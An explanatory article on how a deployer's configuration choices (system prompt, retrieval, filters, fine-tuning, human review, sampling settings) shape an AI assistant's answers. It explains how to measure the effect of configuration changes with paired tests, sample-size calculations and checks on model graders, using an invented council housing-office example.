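# How Deployment Configuration Changes the Outputs of an Organisation's AI System, and How to Document It

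## What an organisation sets when it deploys a model

A language model is a computer program that writes text a small piece at a time, picking each piece as a likely continuation of the text so far. Companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI train these models and sell access to them. Other organisations use the models to build services, such as a bank's mortgage assistant, a hospital's tool for drafting notes or a council's enquiry desk. The company that supplies the model is the provider, and the organisation that uses it is the deployer.

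As well as choosing a model, the deployer writes standing instructions, connects the model to a collection of documents, sets filters on its output, sometimes trains it further on the organisation's own material, and decides whether a member of staff reads the output before anyone acts on it. Together, these decisions make up the deployment configuration. Because configurations differ, two organisations using the same model can give the public different answers to the same question.

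It is not always obvious where the model ends and the configuration begins. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found no clear and consistent definition of either term. They define a model narrowly, as trained parameters (the numbers, also called weights, that training adjusts) and the architecture that determines how to compute with them. A system is one or more models, an interface to the outside world, and the configuration that connects the parts. By these definitions, a system prompt, a document collection and a temperature setting are outside the model, but an adapter (a small set of extra weights produced by further training) is part of it. A filter counts as a model if it is a trained classifier, but not if it is a set of simple rules.

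Sun and colleagues point out that commercial providers often use "model" more loosely, to mean the weights bundled with safety filters and the provider's own system prompt. The base model that a provider supplies may therefore already contain some configuration that the deployer never sees.

### From question to answer

In an invented example, a council's housing office runs an assistant on its website. A tenant writes that the boiler has failed and that there is a newborn in the flat, and asks how quickly the office must repair the boiler.

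Before the model handles any of this, the office's software assembles an input. The input starts with the system prompt, the standing instructions that the tenant does not see. The software then searches the office's documents for passages that match the question and adds the best few, a technique known as retrieval augmentation. The tenant's message usually comes last. The model processes all of it as one long text, though its training leads it to give some parts more authority than others.

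The weights then turn that text into a score for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. A standard formula converts the scores into probabilities. The software picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process on the longer text. Before converting the scores, the software divides each one by a setting called temperature, so a higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. If two candidate words have probabilities of 80% and 20% at a temperature of 1, they have about 94% and 6% at 0.5, and about 67% and 33% at 2. Many current models also write out reasoning before they answer, and a reasoning-effort setting controls how much.

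Before the finished draft reaches the tenant, a filter can block it or replace it with a stock reply. If the office has arranged for review, a housing officer then approves, edits or rejects the draft.

In symbols:

*y* ~ P( · | *W*, *s*, *d*, *x*, *t* )

*z* = *h*( *g*( *y* ) )

The first line means that the draft *y* is a random draw from a probability distribution P over possible texts, and that five things fix this distribution:

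- *W*, the weights, including any adapter
- *s*, the system prompt
- *d*, the retrieved documents
- *x*, the user's question
- *t*, the runtime settings, such as temperature and reasoning effort

In the second line, *g* is the filter, *h* is the human reviewer, and *z* is what the tenant receives. If nobody reviews the draft, *h* returns the output of *g* unchanged. The formula is slightly simplified, because some filters act on the question before the model does, and a good reviewer looks at the question and the policy as well as the draft.

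The squiggle means that each output is one draw from a distribution, and the next draw may differ. In many newer systems *d* also varies, because the model writes its own search queries. *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (2026), a study of one company's deployed retrieval system, found that the same question led to different searches and different answers from run to run.

### One question, five answers

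Suppose the office's current policy is to repair a boiler within 24 hours if a child under one lives in the home, and within three working days otherwise. Under the old policy, everyone waited five working days. The office and the replies below are invented.

| Configuration | Symbol that changed | What the tenant receives |
|---|---|---|
| Plain system prompt, nothing else | (starting point) | "Landlords usually treat a heating failure as urgent, especially with a baby at home. Please ask your landlord about timescales." |
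| Plain prompt, with the current repair policy retrieved | *d* | "Within 24 hours, because a child under one lives in your home." |
| Policy retrieved, with a strict legal-advice filter added | *g* | "I can't advise on legal rights or duties. Please contact an advice service." |
| Plain prompt, no retrieval, after fine-tuning on outdated replies | *W* | "We aim to repair boilers within five working days." |
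| The fine-tuned draft, after an officer's correction | *h* | "Within 24 hours. An engineer will come tomorrow morning, and we can lend you heaters today." |

The plain reply is sensible but useless here, because the office is the landlord. The legal-advice filter is worse because it blocked a correct draft. A question about how quickly the office "must" act looks like a question about legal duty, and a strict filter cannot detect that the office's own policy contains the answer. The fine-tuned reply is probably the most dangerous of the five. It is fluent and sounds like the housing office because the model was trained on the office's material, so a tenant has no reason to doubt it.

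### How long each choice lasts, and who controls it

The five choices differ a good deal in how permanent they are. Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026), in *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*, sort 48 ways of changing an existing model, partly by how long each change lasts. An instruction typed for a single request lasts only for that request. A production system prompt or a document collection leaves the weights alone but persists from one version to the next, so editing it changes the system for everyone. The taxonomy counts weight updates as permanent, which is slightly misleading for adapters, because the deployer can detach an adapter kept as a separate module and recover the original model intact. Once someone merges the adapter into the weights, restoring the original model requires reloading a saved copy.

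Afdideh and colleagues leave filters and human review out of their taxonomy because neither changes the model's parameters or its input. They add that both may still matter to a regulator. Filters and review also matter to the tenant with the cold flat, so the table below includes them.

| Choice | Symbol | How long it lasts and how to undo it | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | *s* | Until the next edit; restore the earlier text | Deployer, within the provider's rules |
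| Retrieval | *d* | Passages last for one request, the collection until someone changes it; restore the earlier collection and search settings | Deployer |
| Safety tuning and filters | *W* and *g* | Tuning lasts as long as the model version; a filter lasts until someone changes it | Provider tunes the model and may run its own filters; deployer can add more |
| Fine-tuning with an adapter | *W* | Until removal; detach the adapter, or reload the original if someone has merged it | Deployer, where the provider permits it |
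| Human review | *h* | Until the office changes its working rules or staffing; restore the earlier arrangement | Deployer |

Reversing any of these changes does not alter answers the assistant has already given. If it told forty tenants "five working days" on Monday, they will still have that answer after the organisation detaches the adapter on Tuesday.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) distinguishes between the developer who trains a model, the deployer who serves it, the end user who queries it and the fine-tuner who alters it. One organisation can hold more than one of these roles. A housing office that writes a prompt and trains an adapter is both deployer and fine-tuner, and it can damage its system in either role.

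The provider influences more of the configuration than the table suggests, including how the model treats the system prompt. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that instructions can come from OpenAI, developers (called deployers here) and users, that each instruction has a level of authority, and that the model should follow the higher authority when two conflict. The housing office's system prompt therefore outranks the tenant's message but not OpenAI's rules. If a sentence in the prompt seems to have no effect, a higher-ranking rule may be overriding it.

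A deployer can change only the runtime settings that the provider offers. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) record that Claude Haiku 5.5, launched on 7 October, can reject requests that set temperature or top_p, a related setting that limits sampling to the most likely tokens. On Claude Opus 5.5, launched two weeks earlier, the deployer cannot switch reasoning off and can only adjust its depth through an effort setting. An office that had lowered the temperature to keep its answers consistent would lose that control if it moved to a model that rejects the setting.

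A deployer may also have no choice about switching models. On 30 September Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 from its API (application programming interface, the channel through which one program calls another) on 30 November, which gave deployers two months to switch. A deployer that downloads a model's weights, *W*, and runs them itself avoids this problem, because nobody can withdraw them. But it has to do the hosting, and much of the safety work, that a provider would otherwise do.

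A deployer that rents a model is also limited in what it can know about that model. *Silent Updates* (2026), an examination of what providers disclose after release, found no documented way at any provider for an outsider to check that the weights, system prompt and classifier settings in service match those of the system the provider evaluated. The deployer can record the model name returned with each answer, but it has to trust that the name still refers to the same system.

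*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose mortgage assistant steers a customer towards an unsuitable product. The bank had fine-tuned a rented model on old customer-service transcripts, written prompt templates, set the generation controls, connected a product catalogue and added guardrails. Months later, its investigators need to know which version of each was in use during that conversation. The paper notes that in many real organisations this information is scattered across configuration files, logs and email threads.

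### Why a test of the base model is not enough

A good score on a provider's published tests does not show that a system built on the model will behave well, partly because the model is only one of the things that determine the system's behaviour. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) write deployed behaviour as *B* = *f*(*M*, *S*, *C*), where *M* is the model's weights, *S* is the scaffolding around them (prompt, memory, retrieval, tools, user interface) and *C* is the context, including users and oversight. They imagine two clinical assistants with identical weights. One answers a question about a drug interaction immediately, while the other must first ask about the patient's history, current medicines and allergies. Because *M* is the same in both, no test of *M* can distinguish them. A base-model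 score would be enough to predict deployed behaviour only if *S* and *C* stayed fixed or made no difference, and in practice neither is true.

*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compares seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google by putting identical questions to each through the API and through the company's own chat product. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API on average, but the gap varied widely. GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 94% through the API and 75% in the chat product on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun or blank refers to, while GPT 5.3 Instant did slightly better in the chat product on a test of social bias. Rankings also changed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 by five points on WinoGrande through the API but scored just below it in the chat product.

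Wang and colleagues then tried to close the gap by changing the API setup. Adding publicly circulated copies of the chat products' system prompts reduced the average size of the gap only from 6.5 points to 6.4 (counting differences in either direction), and changing temperature and reasoning settings did not account for it either. They could not confirm that both channels served exactly the same weights, so part of the gap may come from *W*. A deployer cannot rule this out either.

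A test of safety behaviour in one channel can badly mispredict behaviour in another. *Not the Same Protector* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested models from four providers with one distressed account of an injury after a fight, 30 times each through the API and through the provider's voice app. None of the 120 API responses asked whether the person was safe, while between 4 and 22 of the 30 responses from each voice app did. The study used only one story, and the apps ran different model versions from the API, so the results don't establish which part of the configuration caused the difference.

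A deployer also cannot test the model once, test the prompt once, and add up the results, because the parts interact. Vishwarupe and colleagues tried four scaffolds on three models. Coders who did not know which scaffold was in use rated how well each answer helped the user to check it, on a scale from 0 to 2. A prompt that asked for such help raised Claude Opus 4.7's score from 0.42 to 2.00, but GPT-4o scored 0.33 under all four scaffolds. Each pairing had 15 transcripts and the models have since had successors, so the exact figures will not carry over to a current system. Even so, a prompt that works on one model may do nothing on its replacement. In *Augur* (2026), a study of a tool for rehearsing reactions to policy changes, one fine-tuned model scored 73% under its usual prompt and 0% under a generic one. There were only 11 test cases, and the failure was largely one of format, since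 fine-tuning had tied the model's answers closely to its usual prompt.

The best argument for base-model testing is that it scales, because everyone can run the same benchmark on every model and compare results, whereas each deployment is different. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept the value of comparison and propose standard scaffolds so that tests of whole systems become comparable too. Comparability matters less to a deployer than to a researcher. The housing office can reasonably use published scores to draw up a shortlist, but after that it has one system to judge and doesn't need to compare it with everyone else's. It needs to put the boiler question, and a few hundred others, to the complete system with the prompt, documents, filter and officer in place.

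Even a good test of the complete system may not show which part produced the result. *AI Companions for Young Adult Caregivers* (2026) compared a fine-tuned assistant with its base model under the same system prompt, which asked for practical, concise answers. The fine-tuned version was more practical, but it had been trained on brief replies and may simply have followed the prompt more closely than the base model did. According to the paper, separating the two effects would require varying the prompt while holding the model fixed.

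## Measuring the effect of a configuration change

When a housing office edits its system prompt, some answers change because of the edit, while others would have changed anyway because the same configuration can answer the same question differently each time. To measure the edit's effect, the office has to ask both configurations the same questions and account for this variation. The main statistical test for doing so dates from 1947, but guidance on applying such methods to language models is recent. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice introducing draft guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, lists deployers among its intended readers.

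### The procedure

1. Define the task and its errors. For the boiler question, a correct answer gives the deadline that applies to that household. Telling a family with a newborn to wait three days is a worse error than referring them to an officer, so the office should count the two separately. It should also decide now how large a change would matter.
2. Draw test cases from real use. A random sample of past enquiries, with personal details removed, will include the misspelt and vague ones that staff would never think to invent. The office can add rare but serious cases on purpose, but it should report them separately because they would distort the average. An officer then writes the correct answer to each case.
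3. Fix a baseline by saving the exact prompt, documents, model version, filters and settings.
4. Change one thing.
5. Run both configurations on the same cases, several times each. Alternating between them means that a change on the provider's side is likely to affect both.
6. Compare the results case by case.
7. Read the cases that changed, in both directions.

A team that keeps adjusting a prompt until it passes the test cases has partly fitted the prompt to those cases. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), written by a group of government bodies, therefore recommends a tuning set and a separate final set that nobody looks at during tuning. It suggests using 70–80% of the cases for tuning and 20–30% for the final test, but adds that absolute numbers matter more than percentages. For example, if an office with 400 cases kept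 back only 100, and the change affected correctness on 12% of them, it could reliably detect only gains of nearly 10 percentage points or more. The office would do better to work out the size of the final set first and tune on the remaining cases.

### Why identical runs differ

At any temperature above 0 the software draws tokens at random, so some variation is normal. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 285 short dilemmas to nine models, four times each. The models had to choose whether to first help a person or animal at little risk or save an object about to be damaged. GPT-5.6 Sol never switched between the two options on 92% of the prompts, compared with 65% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

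Even at a temperature of 0, when the software always takes the highest-scoring token, the same input often produces different outputs, because computers round numbers and the order of additions can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with the 100, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 after each addition and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds to 101. A language model does an enormous number of such additions, and their order can depend on how many other customers' requests the server is handling. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, the calculation can be perfectly repeatable for a given batch of requests, but the customer's request may land in a different batch each time. Fixing the random seed does not solve this, since the seed controls only the random draws.

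These rounding differences are tiny, so at temperature 0 they matter only when two tokens are almost tied. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared a small model's top choices at 32,640 next-token steps when texts were run one at a time and in batches of 32. The top choice changed 62 times (0.19%), always within the 4% of steps where the two leading scores were closest. Running the texts singly a second time changed nothing, so batching was the cause. One changed token can alter the rest of an answer. In the paper's test on maths word problems, 53.8% of complete answers were not identical at the two batch sizes.

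Storing numbers in 32 bits instead of 16 removed the changes but required roughly twice the memory and computation. A deployer that hosts its own model could do this, but one that rents a model usually can't. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty also found that the batching effect was absent at some input lengths and present at others. An office that checks repeatability with a single test message may therefore see perfect consistency and wrongly conclude that it has no problem.

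Rounding adds to the ordinary randomness at higher temperatures too. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that rounding has a significant effect on tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, but a negligible effect on those with probabilities near 0 or 1. Rounding is therefore most likely to change an answer when the model assigns substantial probability to more than one option, such as "24 hours" and "three working days" when the policy is unclear.

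### Running the baseline against itself

The simplest way to measure this background variation is to run the old configuration twice and compare the runs as you would two different systems. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) did this in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, using a Llama model and 25,282 benchmark questions. Rerunning the same command changed whether the answer was right on 1.3% of the questions, although overall accuracy moved by only 0.02 points. Changing only the hardware or the serving software, which in theory should not affect the answers, changed correctness on up to 2.8%. If an office's new prompt changes 2% of cases and a rerun of the old one changes 1.5%, the new prompt probably had little effect.

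Comparing an unmodified model with itself checks the measurement method. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) sampled an unmodified model twice on each of 220 prompts and had a second model grade the answers from 1 to 7. Because both sets of answers came from the same model, the true difference between them was zero. The measured difference was −0.05, with a 95% interval from −0.18 to +0.08, so the method passed. A result clearly away from zero would have pointed to a fault in the grading or the analysis. Individual answers were much less stable than the average. On 40 harder problems with checkable answers, the model's two attempts were both right or both wrong only 31 times.

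### A gain of three points

Suppose the office tests its current prompt (configuration A) and a new one (configuration B) on 400 cases, running each case once with each. A gets 328 right (82%) and B gets 340 right (85%).

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 310 | 18 | 328 |
| A wrong | 30 | 42 | 72 |
| Total | 340 | 60 | 400 |

Both configurations were right on 310 cases and both were wrong on 42. These 352 cases do not help to show which is better, so the comparison rests on the other 48, of which B won 30 and A won 18. The standard error (the typical size of the chance error in the measured gain) is

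*SE* = √( (*f* − *d*²) / *N* )

where *f* is the share of cases whose correctness changed, *d* is the difference in accuracy and *N* is the number of cases. Here that is √((0.12 − 0.03²) / 400), or about 1.7 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of plus or minus 3.4 points around the gain of 3, which runs from −0.4 to +6.4.

A team that ignored the pairing would treat the two scores as if they came from different sets of questions. The standard error would then be √((0.82 × 0.18 + 0.85 × 0.15) / 400), or about 2.6 points, and the interval would be plus or minus 5.1 points. The interval is wider because this calculation counts differences in question difficulty as noise, even though both configurations were tested on the same questions.

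Even the narrower interval includes zero. If neither configuration were better, each of the 48 changed cases would be like a coin toss, and 48 tosses split at least as unevenly as 30 to 18 about 11% of the time. The office can say B is probably better but hasn't established this. It has better evidence that B is not much worse, since a loss of more than half a point is unlikely given the interval. If B is also cheaper or clearer, that may be reason enough to adopt it.

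When a change is meant to preserve quality, such as a move to a cheaper model, the main purpose of the test is to rule out a loss. A finding of "no significant difference" doesn't rule one out, because a very small test will nearly always produce that result. Kaplan's approach is to fix the smallest difference that matters before the run, and to call two systems equivalent only if the whole 90% interval for the difference between them falls within that limit.

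The net gain of 12 correct answers combines 30 cases that only B got right with 18 that only A got right, so correctness changed in 12% of cases. The flip rate, the share of cases whose decision changes between two configurations, could be higher, because the office might give a tenant one wrong deadline under A and a different wrong one under B. If the 18 new errors all concern homes with babies, the office should not launch B, even though B gets more answers right overall.

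The amount of change also does not show whether accuracy rose or fell. When Kübler and colleagues compressed their Llama model with one setting, correctness changed on 8.7% of questions with no loss of accuracy. With another setting, correctness changed on 9.0% of questions and accuracy fell by a statistically significant 0.8 points.

### How many cases the test needs

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the standard formula for the number of cases:

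*N* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*f* − *d*²) / *d*²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%. The 0.84 gives 80% power, so the test will detect a real gain of size *d* four times out of five. For a gain of 3 points when correctness changes on 12% of cases, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.1191 / 0.0009, or about 1,040 cases. The office's 400 cases would detect such a gain only about two times in five.

The number of cases needed depends heavily on *f*. If only 5% of cases changed, about 430 would be enough to detect the same gain. A team therefore needs to estimate *f* as well as the improvement it hopes for before it can calculate the size of its test, and a small pilot is the easiest way to do so. Without pairing, the office would need about 2,400 cases for each configuration. Across 40 comparisons from a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that paired tests typically needed a little under half as many cases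 as unpaired ones.

Kotawala also warns against the common shortcut of taking the sample size from an ordinary unpaired calculator and scaling it down to allow for the correlation between the two systems. With three of the five calculators and formulas examined, this gives only half the number of cases needed. In the office's example, it would give about 520 cases instead of 1,040.

Rearranged, the formula gives the smallest gain that a test of fixed size can reliably detect, about 4.8 points for 400 cases. A smaller observed gain can still be statistically significant. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) describes smaller effects as "only more often missed than found".

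All of these calculations treat the cases as independent. If the office takes 100 enquiries and writes four versions of each, it doesn't have 400 independent cases, because a model that misreads one version will probably misread the others. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles this by resampling whole questions, with all their paraphrases, when it calculates its intervals. Correcting for grouped questions can change the conclusions. In one leaderboard's top ten, the test was too small to separate four of the nine neighbouring pairs, and this rose to six when Kotawala allowed for the grouping of questions by subject.

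Kübler and colleagues suggest saving money by dropping test cases whose results are unlikely to change. They ran a model ten times on 12,032 questions and removed those it always got right or always got wrong, which nearly halved the set but kept most of the changes that mattered. This makes sense for someone testing many compressed versions of one model, but it is riskier for a new prompt or document collection, which may break a case the model always got right.

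### What repeated runs add

Running each case several times and averaging its scores is often cheaper than finding more cases. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two sources of noise. Prediction noise arises because a model answers the same question differently from run to run, and data noise arises because a different sample of questions would have given a different score. With *K* runs of each case, the variance (the square of the standard error) is

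(data variance + prediction variance / *K*) / *N*

Wang examined many model pairs and found that prediction noise was usually the larger part of the total noise in paired comparisons. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest difference an unpaired comparison could detect was about 11 points. Pairing or averaging alone reduced this to about 8, and doing both reduced it to between 2 and 4.

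If two-thirds of the variance in the office's example were prediction noise, running each case five times would shrink the interval from plus or minus 3.4 points to about 2.3. The interval around a 3-point gain would then exclude zero. The number of cases needed for 80% power would fall from 1,040 to about 480. The office would make more than twice as many model calls, but an officer would have about half as many cases to write and check, and the officer time saved is likely to cost more than the extra calls.

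Running the same cases more times cannot make up for a poor choice of cases. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises a 2026 publication on evaluation statistics, distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a test from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The interval for the wider population is wider because it also accounts for which questions happened to be in the test. The office needs to estimate accuracy on the wider population, because tenants will ask new questions next month.

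The organisation should keep the result of each run as well as the average, because each tenant receives only one answer. A case that the system gets right in three runs out of five is a different problem from one it always gets wrong.

### Testing two choices together

Changing one thing at a time shows what that change does with everything else held fixed. It does not show what happens when two changes go live together. For that, the office needs all four combinations, run on the same cases. Suppose it is considering both retrieval and fine-tuning, and finds these accuracies:

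| | No fine-tuning | Fine-tuning | Effect of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 70% | 76% | +6 |
| Retrieval | 80% | 79% | −1 |
| Effect of retrieval | +10 | +3 | |

If the two effects added up, the full system would score 70 + 10 + 6 = 86%. It scores 79%, so the interaction is minus 7 points. Retrieval adds 10 points to the original model's score but only 3 to the fine-tuned model's. A team that tested each change separately would have approved both, then launched a system that scored one point below retrieval alone and cost more to build.

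Some shortfall is normal when two changes correct the same mistakes. On its own, retrieval removes a third of the original errors, and fine-tuning removes a fifth. If each still removed that share when the two were combined, errors would fall from 30% to 16% and accuracy would reach 84%. The real system falls well short of that too, so the two changes may be working against each other. The first cases to read are those that retrieval alone gets right and the combination gets wrong.

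An interaction is harder to measure than a single effect because it is a difference between two differences and carries the noise of both. If the two differences have similar, unrelated noise, detecting an interaction takes about twice as many cases as a single effect of the same size. With 400 cases, and correctness changing on about 20% of them in each comparison, the interval around the minus 7 would be roughly plus or minus 6. The number of combinations also grows quickly, from four with two choices to 32 with five. Most teams will have to test only the pairs they have reason to suspect, such as two changes that both affect where the model gets its facts.

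### What to measure besides accuracy

| Measure | What the office would count |
|---|---|
| Flip rate | Cases where the decision changes, compared with a rerun of the baseline |
| Abstention | Times the model says it cannot answer, split by whether the policy contained the answer |
| Refusal | Harmless requests refused, and harmful ones accepted |
| Group differences | Changes in outcome when only the tenant's name, language or circumstances change |
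| Tone | Ratings for clarity and courtesy, and whether the reply sounds surer than the evidence allows |
| Cost | Price per answer, waiting time, and minutes an officer spends correcting drafts |

Several of these measures can move in opposite directions. A configuration that makes the assistant decline every difficult question will raise its accuracy on the questions it answers, but it will help fewer people. Accuracy also doesn't show how the model reached its answer. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a retrieved passage which wrongly claims that cracking knuckles causes arthritis. A model that correctly says it doesn't may have noticed the error or ignored the passage. An assistant that ignores passages will give wrong answers as soon as the council changes its policy, so the office should also check whether each answer depends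 on the document supplied.

An average across all enquiries can also hide differences between types of enquiry. One form of compression that Kaplan tested lowered scores by 0.1 points out of 7 on simple arithmetic problems and by 1.1 on multi-step mathematics. The office should therefore report repairs, rent and homelessness separately, although the interval for each category will be wider than for all enquiries together.

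Measuring differences between groups of people needs particular care because the samples are usually small. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing fairness with matched pairs of prompts, raised its refusal test from 30 pairs to 50 after a calculation showed that 30 would reveal only flagrant one-sidedness. Even with 50 pairs, the test can reliably detect a three-to-one imbalance only if the system treats the two prompts differently in about 30 of them. An office that tests 20 pairs of names and finds no significant difference has learned very little about whether its system treats people equally.

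The more measures a team checks, the more likely one is to look significant by chance. With 20 independent measures and no real effects, the probability of at least one false alarm at the 5% level is about 64%. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, corrects for this across every comparison made, including any the user might prefer not to report. Naming one or two main measures before the test and treating the rest as leads to follow up also helps.

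### How far to trust a model that grades

Checking thousands of answers by hand is slow, so many teams have a second language model grade them. These graders are fairly consistent, though they can give the same wrong score each time. When Kaplan had Claude Sonnet 5 grade a fifth of the answers twice, the two scores matched 86% of the time and never differed by more than one point.

The choice of grader can affect the score more than anything else in the test. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) analysed 141 responses from a safety benchmark and attributed 43.8% of the variance in the estimated score to the choice among three graders. A further 16.7% came from graders disagreeing about particular responses. In the paper's safety and political-ideology applications, the usual standard errors were 53–70% smaller than those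 that allowed for such choices. Adding test cases does not remove the error from the choice of grader, because a lenient grader will be lenient on all of them. Using three graders and three wordings of the grading prompt nearly halved the standard error, at nine times the cost.

Rewording the grading prompt made almost no difference in Messing's safety test. But *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) found that changing the prompt's format moved one grader's results by more than 5 points, while changing the grader's temperature moved them by at most 0.6. The two findings are compatible because Messing varied only the phrasing and kept the answer format and scoring method fixed. The format effect also differed in a second pairing of grader and model. A team should settle the format early and use the same one for both configurations.

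It is tempting to think that a biased grader does no harm in a comparison, because it is equally biased towards both sides. This is true only if it makes the same errors on both. If the true accuracy is *θ*, and the grader recognises a share *q*₁ of correct answers and a share *q*₀ of wrong ones, the score it reports is

*p* = *θq*₁ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *q*₀)

Suppose a grader marks 95% of correct answers as correct and 80% of wrong answers as wrong. The office's configurations, which are 82% and 85% accurate, will then score 81.5% and 83.75%, which shrinks the gain from 3 percentage points to 2.25. Now suppose that both configurations are 82% accurate, but B's answers sound more confident and the grader catches only 60% of its mistakes. B will score 85.1% against A's 81.5%, a gain of 3.6 points that comes entirely from the grader's errors.

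*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows how to correct such scores by estimating *q*₁ and *q*₀ from a sample that people have labelled. The correction can make results worse if a team estimates these values on one system and applies them to another. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared two models on biology questions and found that the same grader judged one model's answers much more accurately than the other's. In one comparison, applying the same correction to both models reversed the result, favouring the worse model with high confidence. Fiedler recommends checking the grader separately on each system.

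For the office, this means having an officer label a random sample of answers from both A and B without knowing which is which. Li and colleagues also hid the model's identity from their graders, used two graders for each response, and sent disagreements to a third. The officer should also read all 48 cases on which the grader reported a change, because the measured result depends on them. This would take perhaps an afternoon.

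## Writing and changing prompts

The system prompt is the easiest part of a configuration to change, because a new version can go live in minutes and doesn't require training a model or rebuilding a document collection. The prompt tends to grow because staff add a sentence after each complaint and seldom remove one.

### How a prompt changes the answer

A prompt acts only through the text that the weights process. The housing office could change its boiler answers through any of the following:

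- An instruction such as "state the repair deadline" makes replies that contain a deadline more likely.
- A sample reply shows what length, tone and layout to use, but it can also convey things nobody intended. If every sample mentions three working days, the model may give that deadline to a family with a newborn.
- A role description such as "you are a housing officer" favours the vocabulary and assumptions of text by or about housing officers.
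- An answer format limits what the model can express. A yes-or-no answer leaves no room for "yes, if there is a baby in the home".
- The order of the material affects how much influence each part has.

Even two prompts with the same meaning can produce different answers, and Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer an explanation. A model represents its input as long lists of numbers, which it transforms in a series of layers. One might expect two equivalent prompts to end up with similar numbers. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between them instead grew from almost 0 to about 70 across the layers. To a first approximation,

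|change in the log-probability of the next token| ≤ *G* × *D*

where *D* is the distance between the prompts at a given layer, and *G* measures how strongly the log-probability responds to the numbers there. A large *D* leaves room for a large change but does not guarantee one. When Liu and Chu forced *D* to zero at a chosen layer, the model became less sensitive to wording. Their models had at most 4 billion parameters, so the work helps to explain the effect but cannot predict its size in a current commercial model.

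### Asking for a decision or a score

*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026), a hiring audit, shows how much the answer format matters. The researchers asked four open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) to judge resumes for 14 jobs in India, from software engineer to orthopaedic surgeon. Each job had a baseline resume with evidence of every required qualification and no preferred extras. The researchers then removed evidence of up to three required qualifications, added evidence of up to three preferred ones, or did both, in every combination. This gave 15 versions for each job and 210 in all. Because the rest of the resume stayed the same, they knew which version ought to do better. Domain experts compared some pairs of versions, and about 80% of their judgments matched the intended order.

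Each model judged each resume 20 times at temperature 0, for a total of 16,800 evaluations. The audit compared six forms of judgment:

| Form | What the model returns |
|---|---|
| Pass/fail | Shortlist or reject |
| Grade | A suitability category from 1 to 5 |
| Score | A number from 0 to 100 |
| Rubric | Present, absent or unclear, for each qualification |
| Pair | The stronger of two resumes, or a tie, in both orders |
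| List | A ranking of four resumes, in all 24 orders |

The next table shows how many of the 14 jobs had a lower average judgment after three required qualifications were removed from a resume. For pass/fail, lower means that the model shortlisted the resume less often.

| Model | Pass/fail | Grade, 1–5 | Score, 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 5 | 10 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12 | 14 | 14 |
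| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 2 | 10 | 14 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 11 | 13 | 14 |

The comparison somewhat favours the 0–100 scale, because any fall in the average score counted, however small. Random variation alone would lower the score in about half the jobs but would rarely change a shortlisting rate already at 100%. Still, 13 or 14 jobs out of 14 is far more than half. The scale's advantage was less consistent for small differences. With one qualification missing, DeepSeek's grade fell in 13 jobs and its score in only 11.

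Pass/fail answers can hide differences in scores, as MiniMax's judgments of the backend software engineer show. The original resume had a mean score of 72.0. Removing three required qualifications lowered the mean to 59.5, and adding three preferred ones to the original raised it to 81.2. MiniMax shortlisted every version every time. A recruiter who saw only these decisions could not have known that one candidate lacked at least half of the job's requirements.

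An organisation needs a cutoff to act on a score, and the right cutoff depends on the model. Roy and colleagues found that the cutoff that best reproduced a model's own pass/fail decisions was 53 for MiniMax, 56 for Nemotron, and 73 for both DeepSeek and GPT-OSS. A candidate with a score of 60 would pass with two of the models and fail with the other two, so an organisation that switches models has to set its cutoff again. It is safer to base the cutoff on a sample of cases that people have already judged than on the model's own decisions, which may be wrong. For example, the weakened engineer's 59.5 is above MiniMax's cutoff of 53, so that cutoff repeats the original mistake.

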